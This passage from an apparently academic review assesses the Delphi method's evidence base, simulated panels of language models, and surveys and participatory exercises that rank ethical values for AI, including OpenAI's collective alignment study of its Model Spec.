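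Dalkey's data show signs of both processes. The further a student's answer was from the median, the more likely the student was to change it and the larger the change. Distance from the truth had a much weaker effect. Conformity cannot explain everything, because the median improved, and it would have stayed where it was if students had only moved towards it. Even so, Dalkey concluded that the groups' answers had converged more than the gain in accuracy justified. Groups whose first answer was very accurate tended to get worse.

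Before feedback, a wide spread of answers suggests that the group's judgement may be wrong, because Dalkey's groups made larger errors on questions that divided them. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, found an even stronger relationship when eight groups of about 20 people made predictions. After feedback, a given spread went with a larger error than it had before. Researchers should therefore publish the first-round spread, which many Delphi reports leave out, along with the final one.

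Anonymity reduces the pressure to conform but doesn't remove it. Bolger and Wright's *Improving the Delphi process* concludes from social psychology that panellists still feel a pull towards the majority, and that they may treat another person's confidence as a sign of status even though it is a poor guide to expertise. *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly* found substantial social influence in a multiple-choice experiment modelled on Delphi, even though participants saw only a summary of the group's answers. Conformity also distorts measures of consensus. In simulations by Birko and colleagues, how readily panellists gave way strongly affected seven of the nine measures, and the IQR was one of the two exceptions.

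### Sackman's critique and the later reviews

RAND, where Delphi began, also published one of the harshest attacks on it. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) judged the method by the professional standards for opinion questionnaires and for experiments on people, and called it an "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated technique in principle and probably in practice". Sackman wanted researchers to stop using it until experiments had established its principles, except perhaps to explore ideas informally. Helmer replied that the attack rested almost entirely on misconceptions, and the journal *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an issue to responses in 1975.

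Sackman's criticism of the evidence was fair, because Dalkey had tested students on almanac questions, while most Delphi users were asking experts about policy and technology. The proposed remedy, better questionnaires designed with trained social scientists, would produce clearer items and better samples, but it couldn't show whether a ranking of values was correct.

Later reviews were more favourable to Delphi. *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets* (Graefe and Armstrong, 2010) reports that Woudenberg's 1991 review found Delphi slightly more accurate than unstructured discussion. *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999) found that Delphi did better than a plain average of separate answers in 12 studies, worse in two and equally well in two. Compared with ordinary group discussion, it did better in five studies, worse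 in one and equally well in two. The review found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured methods.

Delphi's score of 12 to two against averaging is stronger evidence than its score of five to one against discussion. If the methods compared were equally accurate, a split at least as uneven as 12 to two would occur only about 1 per cent of the time, and one at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22 per cent of the time. The score against discussion fell to three to one when Graefe and Armstrong removed two studies that had not measured accuracy on numerical questions. The scores also don't show how large the improvements were, and in Dalkey's experiments they were small.

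### Meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets

Graefe and Armstrong then compared four methods. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each method, and asked ten factual questions whose answers were percentages, such as the share of Americans aged 65 or over in 2000.

Some groups met and agreed on an answer. In nominal groups, members wrote down their own estimates, discussed them and then wrote final estimates alone. Delphi groups typed estimates and comments into a computer, saw everyone's responses without names, then estimated again. In prediction markets, participants used play money to trade contracts that paid out according to the right answer, so the final price served as the group's estimate.

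| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Questions significantly better than meetings | Questions significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 2 | 0 |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 1 | 1 |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 0 | 3 |
| Meetings | 7.21 | – | – |

The overall differences between the methods were not statistically significant, but only Delphi significantly improved on the average of its members' first estimates. That comparison is the most relevant to a research team deciding whether to run a second round, and it supports running one, at least for factual questions.

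Participants preferred talking to each other, and nominal groups received the best ratings on most aspects of the experience, such as cooperation and satisfaction. Delphi participants perceived the most disagreement but had the most confidence in their group's answers, while people in meetings had the least confidence. Since Delphi and nominal groups were close in accuracy, a hospital that can bring its stakeholders together might reasonably choose a nominal group. Earlier experiments don't rule this out. Graefe and Armstrong cite one in which nominal groups beat Delphi and two that found no difference.

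The students had no bosses in the room, which probably made the meetings and the nominal groups look better than they would in a workplace. In a hospital, a nurse who has just argued with the head of radiology may not feel free to write down a different answer, even privately. The students also had little to teach one another, because the questions were about the American population and none of them was likely to have special knowledge of it. Graefe and Armstrong expect structured methods to help more when each participant knows something that the others don't.

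In a field experiment described in *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods*, prediction markets did as well as Delphi on long-term forecasts, but they can't be used to rank values because there is no outcome to determine who gets paid.

### Reasons, panel size, expertise and rounds

In many Delphi studies, panellists see the reasons behind the answers as well as the averages. Dalkey tested the effect of sharing reasons by asking students to explain any second-round answer that fell outside the middle half of the first-round answers. The whole group read a summary of the explanations before answering a third time, while a control group saw only the medians and quartiles. The reasons did not improve accuracy, but they came from students who were also guessing, and Dalkey did not test feedback that contained hard information. A nurse's comment that the system freezes whenever two people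 log in is hard information, so the experiment is not a reason to drop comments from stakeholder studies. In Graefe and Armstrong's experiment, all the Delphi groups could exchange comments, so the effect of comments can't be separated from the effect of numbers.

Dalkey drew random groups of different sizes from the students' answers and found that the average error kept falling as groups grew to 29 members, the largest size tested. Two groups answering the same questions also gave more similar answers as they grew. These results fit the advice of Manyara and colleagues to recruit at least 60 people. However, adding members can only average out errors that differ from person to person. Dalkey's groups were further from the truth than random variation could explain, so the students must have shared some errors, which adding more students like them would not have removed.

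Self-rated expertise was a poor way to choose panellists. Subgroups of students who rated themselves as more knowledgeable or confident were never more accurate than the whole group. The group's average self-rating was more useful, because it was higher on questions that the group answered well. The risk study that let experts rate only areas where they claimed expertise may have fared better, since they could judge their expertise by their professional experience. Its researchers could still have collected confidence ratings for each question and reported them beside the results.

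In Dalkey's four-round sessions, answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards. The sessions had no control group, so the cause of the decline is unclear, but the results give researchers no reason to keep adding rounds until the panel agrees.

### Rankings without an answer key

None of these experiments shows that Delphi rounds improve a ranking of responsibility features. The explanation based on holdouts applies only if there is a right answer that some people are closer to. A patient who keeps rating an appeal route 9 may know what it is like to wait for a second opinion, while an administrator who keeps rating it 2 may know what the staff would cost. Feedback could teach each of them something, but agreeing on 6 wouldn't make 6 more accurate than their original ratings.

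Panellists can conform even on questions that have no right answer. If 21 clinicians and six patients see one median for the whole panel, it will mostly reflect the clinicians' views, and patients who move towards it will hide a disagreement that the hospital needs to know about. Showing a separate median for each group would reduce this risk. Dalkey mentions some evidence that feedback produces very little convergence when people are only saying how they feel. A sharp rise in agreement on a question of value is therefore a reason to check whether critics left or the wording changed before concluding that people persuaded one another.

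The experiments apply more directly to the factual parts of a rating. Researchers could ask about those parts separately and include a few questions whose answers the hospital already has, such as how often doctors overrule its current system. If feedback moved the panel away from those answers, the researchers would have good reason to use first-round estimates for the other factual questions. To measure conformity, they could show the median to a random half of the panel and only the comments to the rest.

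### Panels made of language models

Some researchers now replace the human panellists with language models. In *PSI-Delphi*, a technical report from December 2025, Khan and Prithula do this for a value judgement. They ask Gemini 3 Pro, ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepSeek v3 to score, from 5 to 10, how strongly six items (including students, educational data and institutions) deserve protection when schools use generative AI. Each model gives scores and reasons, sees the others' anonymised scores and reasons, and may revise its own. The rounds continue until the scores agree closely enough, and each item's average score becomes its official weight.

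Each model must restate the task before scoring, and the procedure excludes any model that redefines a key term or adds assumptions. This keeps the scores comparable, but the same check would exclude a student who objected that the list left out teachers. Researchers running a human panel would want to hear that objection.

Khan and Prithula measure agreement partly with a statistic that treats the raters as a random sample from a larger population. Their raters are three commercial models, which are not such a sample, and it is unclear what the population would be. The models might agree only because they learned from similar texts on ethics. Khan and Prithula present the method as an aid to early scoping and not as a replacement for human experts, which is about as much as the design can support.

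The best evidence that simulated panels can be accurate comes from factual estimates. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) had one model play five experts with different backgrounds. The panel estimated how often an AI agent would succeed on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the results of other agents. Across three sets of tasks, the panels played by GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Predicting the other agents' average success rate gave errors of 12.3 to 20.0 points. However, the panels were overconfident. The simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true figure in only 39 to 80 per cent of cases, depending on the tasks and the model.

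These tests used a single round without feedback, so they show that the models can estimate but not whether Delphi rounds help them. Lorenz and Fritz used two rounds when they repeated three human studies, two on cybersecurity and one on melting ice sheets. The simulated panels agreed with the human experts on most quantities. The two groups differed most on long-range projections and open-ended counts, where the human panels were also least certain.

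In a study of ransomware, the models consistently disagreed with the experts. The models' written reasons led Lorenz and Fritz to an ambiguity in the question, and the gap closed once they clarified it. This suggests that simulated panels could be useful for finding badly worded items before asking busy people to rate them. However, Lorenz and Fritz noticed the problem because they had human answers to compare with, so a hospital that used only models might have accepted the first result.

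Simulated panels can miss disagreement among experts. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, repeated a Delphi study in which 24 experts had answered 180 questions about AI in pathology. In 2024, they asked three models (ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3) each question five times, at three levels of randomness. Every combination of model and randomness level reached consensus on more questions than the experts, who had agreed on 141.

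This is a poor sign for a simulation, although Pantanowitz and colleagues count it in the models' favour. The experts were divided on 39 questions, and a faithful copy of the panel would have been too. At the lowest level of randomness, a model gives almost the same answer every time, so five answers will agree even if they are wrong. The models matched the experts more often as randomness increased. The study also never gave the five copies one another's answers, so it left out the feedback that defines a Delphi study.

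Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and that is why their agreement is weak evidence. If the errors of n panellists have a correlation of r with one another, averaging their answers is worth as much as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.8, five copies are worth about 1.2 independent panellists and a hundred copies about 1.25. Giving the copies different job titles helps only if it makes their errors less alike. Using different models should help more, but many of them learned from the same material. *AI-assisted assessment of the IFSO consensus on obesity management medications*, which asked 11 models to judge 31 statements by medical experts, declined to treat the models as 11 independent samples for this reason.

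Panels that mix people and AI models raise another concern. *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements* describes earlier experiments in which such panels reached agreement faster than usual. Faster agreement is useful only if the agreed judgement is sound. If the median shown to panellists includes ten near-identical model answers, it can pull people towards a single model's view, and because the answers are anonymous, people cannot see where that view came from.

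Models may still predict what different groups would say. To test this, researchers could take a stakeholder study published after a model's training ended and ask the model to predict the ratings of patients, clinicians and administrators separately. To pass, the model should have to be more accurate than a simple guess, such as giving all three groups the same rating for each item. A model that predicted the overall averages but missed the gap between patients and administrators would be of little use to a hospital deciding whether to fund an appeal route.

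## A survey comparing the public, crowdworkers and AI practitioners

Researchers can also measure the gaps between groups by asking real people the same questions. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (2022), Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues surveyed three groups in the United States to find out whether the people who build AI share the public's priorities: the general public, AI practitioners and crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, such as labelling the data that AI systems learn from. The percentages are dated because the study predates ChatGPT and its four example systems make predictions instead of holding conversations. The method is still current, and researchers running surveys in 2025 and 2026 have met many of the same problems.

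### Choosing and wording the values

The researchers took most of their values from a review of published AI ethics guidelines. They added performance because developers often use it to compare models and decide which to release. They then wrote a short explanation of each value and tested the wording in four pilots with 40, 80, 40 and 160 participants.

The researchers revised the list after the pilots. Participants had trouble with "non-maleficence" and "beneficence", so the researchers replaced them with "safety" and "social good". They specified "human autonomy" to avoid confusion with self-driving cars, and left out "trust" because it was too general and overlapped with other values. The final 12 values were transparency, fairness, safety, accountability, privacy, autonomy, performance, inclusiveness, dignity, social good, sustainability and solidarity.

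Some of the values still overlapped despite their clear wording. According to the explanations, a safe system "performs reliably and safely" and a high-performing one gives accurate results, so someone worried about a wrong diagnosis could choose either value. Accountability covers both legal liability and ways to appeal, so a hospital can't tell from that value's popularity whether patients want a way to appeal.

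The pilots checked whether people understood the explanations but did not establish whether the list included everything people cared about. Even so, this was more testing than many surveys get. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers that used public surveys about AI and found that 38 lacked feedback from participants at the design stage.

### Three tasks and three samples

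In the first task, participants chose the five values they considered most important for AI systems in general. They then read about four systems: one used by a clinic to predict disease, one by a bank to predict whether applicants will repay a loan, one by a marketing company to match advertisements to people, and one by a streaming company to recommend films.

In the second task, participants rated the importance of seven central values, each for one of these systems, on a five-point scale. In the third, they decided between two conflicting values. For example, they read that treating everyone equally might make a system's predictions less accurate, and said whether developers should put fairness or performance first. They could answer "definitely" or "probably" for either value, or "undecided".

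| Group | Recruitment | Before checks | After checks | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public | Survey company Qualtrics, matched to the census by gender, age, race, region and income | 743 | 516 | 31% |
| Crowdworkers | Clickworker platform, $2.80 each | 755 | 607 | 20% |
| AI practitioners | Open call on Twitter (156) and mailing lists at a large technology company (19), with a prize draw | 175 | 140 | 20% |

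Participants had to identify each system after reading about it, as an attention check, and the researchers removed anyone who failed more than once. This probably made the answers more reliable, but it removed almost a third of the public sample, which may then have matched the census less closely. The check may also have excluded people who find such descriptions hard to follow, even though these systems can affect them when they apply for loans or go to hospital.

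### How practitioners could choose fairness more but rate it lower

In the public sample, 76 per cent put safety among their top five values. Performance, privacy and accountability were each chosen by more than 60 per cent. Random choice would have given each value about 42 per cent. Practitioners chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often.

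In *Are We Aligned?*, Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed (2025) found that the public and practitioners shared four of the five values they chose most often. The remaining value was performance for the public and fairness for practitioners. They also gave the same tasks to language models, and the eight most consistent models, all from 2024, chose the practitioners' five values rather than the public's.

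Practitioners nevertheless rated fairness as less important than the public did when considering particular systems. The gap was a little under a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, after adjusting for the system and respondents' backgrounds. Practitioners also rated privacy, safety, accountability and transparency lower.

These results are compatible because people choose by comparing items but can rate each item on its own. Suppose a member of the public rates safety 5 and fairness 4, while a practitioner rates safety 2 and fairness 3. If each can choose only one, the member of the public chooses safety and the practitioner chooses fairness, even though the member of the public rated fairness higher than the practitioner did. The survey shows some of this pattern. Yamani and colleagues report that, after privacy, the public most often called safety and performance "extremely important",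 while practitioners most often said this of fairness and autonomy.

It's less clear why practitioners gave lower ratings. They may care less about these values, or be more reluctant to use the top of the scale because they know what each safeguard would cost. The researchers estimate that the smaller shares of women and Black people in the practitioner sample explain about 15 per cent of the difference, since both groups tended to give higher ratings.

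### Fairness or performance

Most people in all three groups put safety ahead of autonomy and transparency, and privacy ahead of performance and fairness. The choice between fairness and performance divided them most. The public was almost evenly split overall, but the choice depended heavily on the AI system.

| System | Stakes | Value that participants favoured | Shift towards performance, compared with banking |
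|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | High | Fairness | – |
| Marketing | Low | Fairness | 0.11 |
| Streaming | Low | Performance | 0.34 |
| Medical | High | Performance | 0.38 |

The shifts come from a statistical model that adjusts for respondents' group and background. The scale appears to run from −1 (definitely fairness) to 1 (definitely performance). In the same model, practitioners were only 0.09 closer to fairness than the public, a difference that was not statistically significant. Respondents' answers therefore depended far more on which system they were judging than on whether they were AI practitioners.

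The stakes alone can't explain the pattern, because participants favoured performance in one high-stakes system and one low-stakes system. A plausible explanation is that an inaccurate diagnosis can injure a patient, whereas an unfair film recommendation hardly matters. The wording may also have contributed. In the banking description, the system automatically rejected thousands of applications, which draws attention to people losing out, while in the medical one it adjusted thousands of treatment plans.

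A more recent experiment also found that priorities depend on context. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between pairs of imaginary AI systems, each with four of 11 ethical principles. Each participant considered only one area, either medical care, bank loans or education. Privacy, fairness and transparency were the most popular principles overall, but fairness came first for loans and avoiding harm for medical care. Chinese participants gave much less weight to privacy and avoiding harm than the average participant did.

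A hospital should therefore not adopt a ranking from a survey about AI in general, and should check the questions before adopting one from a survey about AI in medicine. The survey question assumed that fairness and accuracy conflicted, so respondents who favoured performance in the medical scenario were not rejecting bias testing. If testing reveals that a system misses disease in one group of patients, fixing the problem could make the system both fairer and more accurate.

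### Who counts as the public and who as a practitioner

Jakesch and colleagues collected 1,263 usable survey responses, far more than a typical Delphi panel, and asked each group the same questions. They also describe how they recruited each sample, which lets readers judge which comparisons to trust.

The public sample is the stronger of the two. Matching it to the census prevents obvious imbalances in age or income, but can't correct for unmeasured differences, such as how much people who join online survey panels trust technology. Pew Research Center's *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* used a panel recruited by randomly sampling home addresses, which gives better grounds for generalising to the country.

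The practitioners volunteered through a call mostly on Twitter, and people interested in ethics were probably more likely to respond. That could have inflated their support for fairness, and it would probably also have raised their importance ratings, so the true gap in ratings may be larger than the survey found. The samples also differed politically, as 52 per cent of the practitioners leaned liberal, against 26 per cent of the public. The researchers estimate that this political difference explains about 27 per cent of the difference in how the two groups evaluated fairness.

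Other samples of practitioners have given different rankings. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies and found four surveys that compared practitioners' priorities, including the one by Jakesch and colleagues. Privacy came first in all four. Fairness and transparency ranked high in surveys published in 2022 and 2023 but lower in those from 2024 and 2025. Deng and colleagues think differences in samples and settings probably explain this, so the drop is not good evidence that practitioners have stopped caring about fairness.

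The gap between practitioners and the public also varies between surveys. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026), 31 per cent of 76 practitioners would let companies train AI on copyrighted work without explicit consent, compared with 4 per cent of 212 members of the public. Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey exchange site, and 30 per cent of their public sample worked in technology. Tech Brew (2025) reported a much smaller gap from another survey, in which 25 per cent of AI researchers in industry and 20 per cent of the UK public would allow training on any publicly available data. Academic AI researchers agreed with the public, so treating practitioners as one group can hide disagreement within it. The two surveys used different wording, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

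Experts and the public hardly differ on some questions. Pew Research Center found that 55 per cent of US adults and 57 per cent of AI experts wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) compared 4,260 AI researchers with the UK public and found that both groups most often selected disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime as harms. However, 36 per cent of the public thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with fewer than 1 per cent of researchers.

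However, a large sample isn't necessarily representative. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 researchers and report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, about 4 per cent of those invited. They also compared an international survey from 2024 with British polls from 2023, whereas Jakesch and colleagues gave all three groups the same survey.

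### Quick answers and hidden minorities

Crowdworkers took a median of eight minutes to complete the survey by Jakesch and colleagues. In that time they chose from 12 values, read about four systems, gave seven ratings, settled five conflicts and answered questions about themselves. Few people can have decided beforehand whether a bank should give up accuracy for fairness, so many answers were probably first reactions. Participants could explain their ratings but didn't have to. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), an interview study with practitioners, criticises the survey format for revealing little about why people prefer one value to another. Jakesch and colleagues themselves recommend adding interviews or focus groups.

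The order of the options can also affect quick answers. Jakesch and colleagues randomised it, along with the order of the two values in each conflict. This stops the order from consistently favouring one value, but it doesn't show how many people would have answered differently if they had seen a different order.

Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, tested how consistently people choose between values by giving 1,649 US adults ten dilemmas twice, with the options reversed the second time. In one dilemma, a user who has had a bad day asks an AI to write a resignation letter. The AI can write it immediately, which respects the user's autonomy, or first go through the user's savings and job prospects. On average, participants chose the same value both times in 79 per cent of the dilemmas. They spent about nine seconds longer on the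 dilemmas where their answers differed, which suggests that they were torn and not just careless.

Averages can also make a strongly held minority view look like mild general support. In the experiment by Carroll and colleagues, replacing solidarity with privacy in one of two otherwise identical systems would raise that system's chance of being chosen from 50 to 56 per cent, according to their model. The model also divides participants into four types. The chance rises to 83 per cent among the 13 per cent of participants who care most about privacy, but stays at about 50 per cent among the largest type, which makes up 47 per cent of participants.

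Carroll and colleagues call this largest type "ethically disengaged" and suggest that its members leave ethics to regulators, since responsibility was the only principle they clearly favoured. Some members may have clicked at random, which would also produce preferences close to zero.

Mitic and colleagues found a similar minority. Safety was the top value for 33 per cent of their participants and equity for 8 per cent, but those who put equity first preferred it to their second choice by a much wider margin. A hospital that looked only at the average would rank equity last and miss how much it matters to these people.

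Group averages are also a poor guide to individuals, so a project team can't rely on a person's group to predict what they want. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, the system, the respondent's group and their background together explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variation in importance ratings, and 3 to 8 per cent of the variation in choices between conflicting values. Respondents who reported experience of discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance.

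### From what people prefer to what developers should do

Jakesch and colleagues do not think developers should simply carry out the majority's wishes, because what people prefer does not establish what ought to happen. The majority's preference for safety over autonomy, for example, does not prove that safety should come first. In their view, opinion data can inform ethical reasoning by exposing developers' assumptions, but can't replace it. They suggest that guidelines could require practitioners to justify any decision that goes against a widely held preference.

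A defender of democracy could reply that the majority deserves the final say even if it is wrong. Nobody elected the developers, and many people affected by a bank's or hospital's system cannot avoid it. Moreira, Constantinides and colleagues (2025), in *The Hall of AI Fears and Hopes*, warn that if policies ignore the public's concerns, people may have to follow rules they consider unfair. A lack of technical knowledge is not a good reason to exclude the public. Jakesch and colleagues accept that laypeople have legitimate knowledge about ethical questions.

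The distinction between "is" and "ought" shows that survey results need a moral premise before they can support a conclusion about what to do. The democrat supplies one, that developers should follow the public on questions of value, so the distinction does not defeat this reply. I think the premise has some force, but an eight-minute survey is a poor substitute for a democratic decision. Respondents heard no arguments from the other side, and the researchers chose the options. Tahaei and colleagues point out that surveys belong on the fourth of eight rungs of Arnstein's ladder, a scale of citizen participation. They consider that rung, "consultation", insufficient on its own.

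Some respondents may also be saying what they want for themselves, while others say what they think would be best for everyone. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) separates the two by asking participants which set of AI principles they would prefer personally and which should govern AI for the US population. Jakesch and colleagues asked what developers should prioritise. People can take that as a prompt to think beyond their own interests, but we can't tell from their answers whether they did.

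Democracies also limit what a majority can impose on a minority, a danger that Moreira and colleagues mention. If most people put performance ahead of fairness in a medical system, the errors may fall mainly on a small group of patients who were outvoted. Majority support is a much weaker justification there than it is for putting privacy ahead of performance. In that case, most people accept less accurate results for themselves, and a developer would need a good reason to overrule them.

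Requiring developers to justify unpopular decisions is a reasonable compromise, but it will achieve little if they are the only ones who judge their reasons. A hospital could publish its reasons and let a patient panel challenge them. The panel should include people from the groups the system works least well for, and the hospital should have to answer to them even when its decision is popular.

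## Public rankings used to set priorities and revise an AI developer's rules

Jakesch and colleagues asked what developers should prioritise, but no developer had promised to respond to the answers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, responded to two other rankings by the public. In 2023, about 1,000 Americans ranked short statements about AI safety, which led to recommendations. In 2025, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked chatbot responses, and OpenAI then changed some of its rules, choosing which ones itself.

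### Voting on pairs of statements

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that develops ways for the public to help govern new technology, ran the first exercise over two weeks in June 2023. According to its *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), the participants matched the US population on gender, age, income and region. OpenAI also sent the poll to some ChatGPT users, but it is unclear whether their votes counted towards the scores.

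Participants saw pairs of endings for a sentence about "making AI safe for the public" and picked the one they preferred from each pair. They could also write their own endings for others to vote on. This format is called a wiki survey because, as on Wikipedia, users write part of the content. The project started the voting with 92 seed statements, and participants added another 44 that passed moderation.

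Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements. They also removed statements the project could not act on, such as a demand that humankind stop dabbling in AI altogether. The ranking therefore can't show how many people would have chosen that option.

The 136 statements make 9,180 pairs, so each participant probably saw only a small share of them. The simplest way to choose pairs is at random, but statements added late then collect fewer votes unless the software shows them more often. The project's report does not state how its platform, All Our Ideas, chose pairs or how many votes each statement received.

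Scores depend on the ratio of wins to losses, so a score of 67 appears to mean that a statement won about two thirds of its contests. Unlike the Bradley–Terry model, a simple win rate does not account for the strength of the opposing statements. A seed statement that collected many votes in the first few days, before participants had added many statements of their own, may have faced easier opponents than a late addition did.

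| Place | Statement (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People fully understand AI and don't rely too much on something they don't understand | 67 |
| 2 | There is enough regulation to make AI a positive for society | 66 |
| 3 | AI has controls for checking facts, can detect hate speech and planned violence, and doesn't answer harmful questions | 64 |
| 4 | AI helps people and doesn't hurt them | 64 |
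| 5 | Nobody uses AI for subversive purposes, and its developers are transparent | 63 |
| 132 | People don't get too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners | 37 |
| 133 | The model "does just repeat" what its user will agree with | 37 |
| 134 | AI models are dangerous and need regulating like nuclear weapons | 35 |
| 135 | AI models can speak as freely as people do | 33 |
| 136 | Get rid of regulations and let AI run wild | 20 |

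Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements. If authorship had no effect on rank, this would happen only about 0.3 per cent of the time. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by the platform's provider, concludes that the public expanded the experts' agenda instead of merely validating it.

Small numbers of votes could explain part of this success. A statement that voters find exactly average has a 19 per cent chance of winning at least 8 of 12 contests, but almost no chance of winning at least 80 of 120. If late additions had few votes, more of them would have landed at the top or bottom by luck. The two lowest statements also read as if participants had written them. Wording may have helped too. The third statement lists several safeguards, so a voter who cares about any one of them has a reason to choose it, and hardly anyone wants AI to hurt people.

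The order within the top five is also uncertain. Reliably distinguishing a score of 67 from one of 63 would take about 1,100 votes per statement, or roughly 75 comparisons per participant.

The evidence that people want some regulation is much stronger, since 46 points separate the second statement from the last. That evidence doesn't show how much regulation they want, and the comparison with nuclear weapons ranked third from last.

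The low score for the statement in 133rd place is hard to interpret. The statement was probably meant to warn against models that flatter their users, but the published version lacks the word "not". If voters saw that version, they may have ranked it low because they disliked flattery.

The project also sorted the statements into 15 categories. Oversight, understanding and governance had the highest average scores, and misuse scored highest among the categories about specific risks. The Collective Intelligence Project concludes that people care more about good governance than about any particular risk. But oversight could reduce many risks at once, so someone who fears misinformation most might still choose a statement about oversight over one about misinformation.

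The project had hoped to learn which risks researchers should build tests for. Most of the leading concerns were about governance, which tests of a model can't settle, so its recommendations also included monitoring AI systems after release, publishing data on how people use them and measuring overreliance. Six participants discussed their concerns with OpenAI. One compared ChatGPT to satellite navigation, which has led people to stop memorising routes. OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation, but did not commit to a particular test or date in its published response.

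### Ranking responses under the Model Spec

The 2025 study was about the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. Each rule has a level of authority. Users can change a default such as the tone of a response, but neither they nor the developers who build on OpenAI's models can override the rules with the highest authority.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how researchers compared this document with people's preferences. Participants did not have to read the document. Each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, written to resemble users' requests, with four possible responses to each. Three responses reflected different opinions about the best way to answer, and the fourth came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants ranked the four responses, explained their rankings, scored ready-made criteria for a good response and wrote their own criteria.

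The researchers then built the Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four responses according to the Model Spec. If its ranking differed from a participant's, the participant might disagree with the Model Spec, or the ranker might have misread it.

People agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, but disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

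OpenAI doesn't define agreement, but it's probably the share of response pairs that the ranker and a participant put in the same order. Four responses make six pairs, so 80 per cent would mean that the ranker and a typical participant matched on nearly five. Two random orders would match on three, on average. However, if one response is so bad that everyone puts it last, the three pairs that include it will always match. Ordering the other three responses at random would then produce 75 per cent agreement on average. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on which responses the researchers generated.

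The ranker's choices may also have matched people's for reasons unrelated to the Model Spec, because its earlier training used data on human preferences. The researchers could test this by having the same model rank the responses without the Model Spec, or with some of the rules reversed. If agreement stayed near 80 per cent, the figure would be poor evidence that people support the Model Spec.

### From disagreements to proposed rules

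OpenAI tried two ways of turning the largest disagreements into rules. In the automated version, a reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, looked for patterns and proposed changes to the Model Spec. The ranker then applied each changed version, and the procedure kept the proposals that brought the ranker's results closer to people's rankings. The model read the conversations either in large batches or one at a time, and the two approaches produced many of the same proposals.

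In the other version, a researcher read the participants' answers and drafted the changes. A reasoning model then judged whether participants' written explanations supported each change, contradicted it or had no bearing on it. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated version missed. But no researcher could read the answers of a much larger group this closely.

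Neither version is guaranteed to find the rule that people had in mind, because many rules fit the same ranking. Suppose most participants prefer a response that bluntly calls a miracle cure a fraud to a longer, gentler one. They may want models to criticise pseudoscience openly, to put patients' safety ahead of politeness, or just to be brief. These rules would lead to different responses to a question about astrology. Written explanations narrow the possibilities, though OpenAI accepts that generalising from them is "not an exact science".

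OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It distinguished clarifications, which make an existing principle easier to understand, from changes to the principles themselves. Two summaries of the study, OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) and LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), report the same decisions on three proposals.

| Proposal | Decision | Reason |
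|---|---|---|
| State that political content for a broad audience is allowed whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to its audience | Rejected | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI supported the idea but wanted more work on safeguards |

The adopted rule still forbids content that exploits the characteristics of a person or demographic group to manipulate them. On these three proposals, OpenAI acted on public input only where it could do so without changing a principle or building new safeguards.

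The study's other effects are difficult to trace. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI credits public input for "several other improvements" in the September 2025 Model Spec but does not list them. In the October edition, OpenAI (2025) tells models to respond supportively to indirect signs of suicidal intent and uses conversion therapy as an example of pseudoscience that is acceptable to criticize. Both passages fit the study's findings, but OpenAI does not attribute them to it. Erotica was still off by default while the company explored how to allow it. Many users had asked for it to be allowed after the first Model Spec came out in May 2024, so the study mostly confirmed demand that OpenAI already knew about.

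### Asking for the criteria directly

The criteria participants had scored were a more direct way to learn why they preferred a response. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned these criteria into a public dataset. For each prompt, participants had rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and they could add and rate their own. After the researchers removed unclear or irrelevant entries, about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained.

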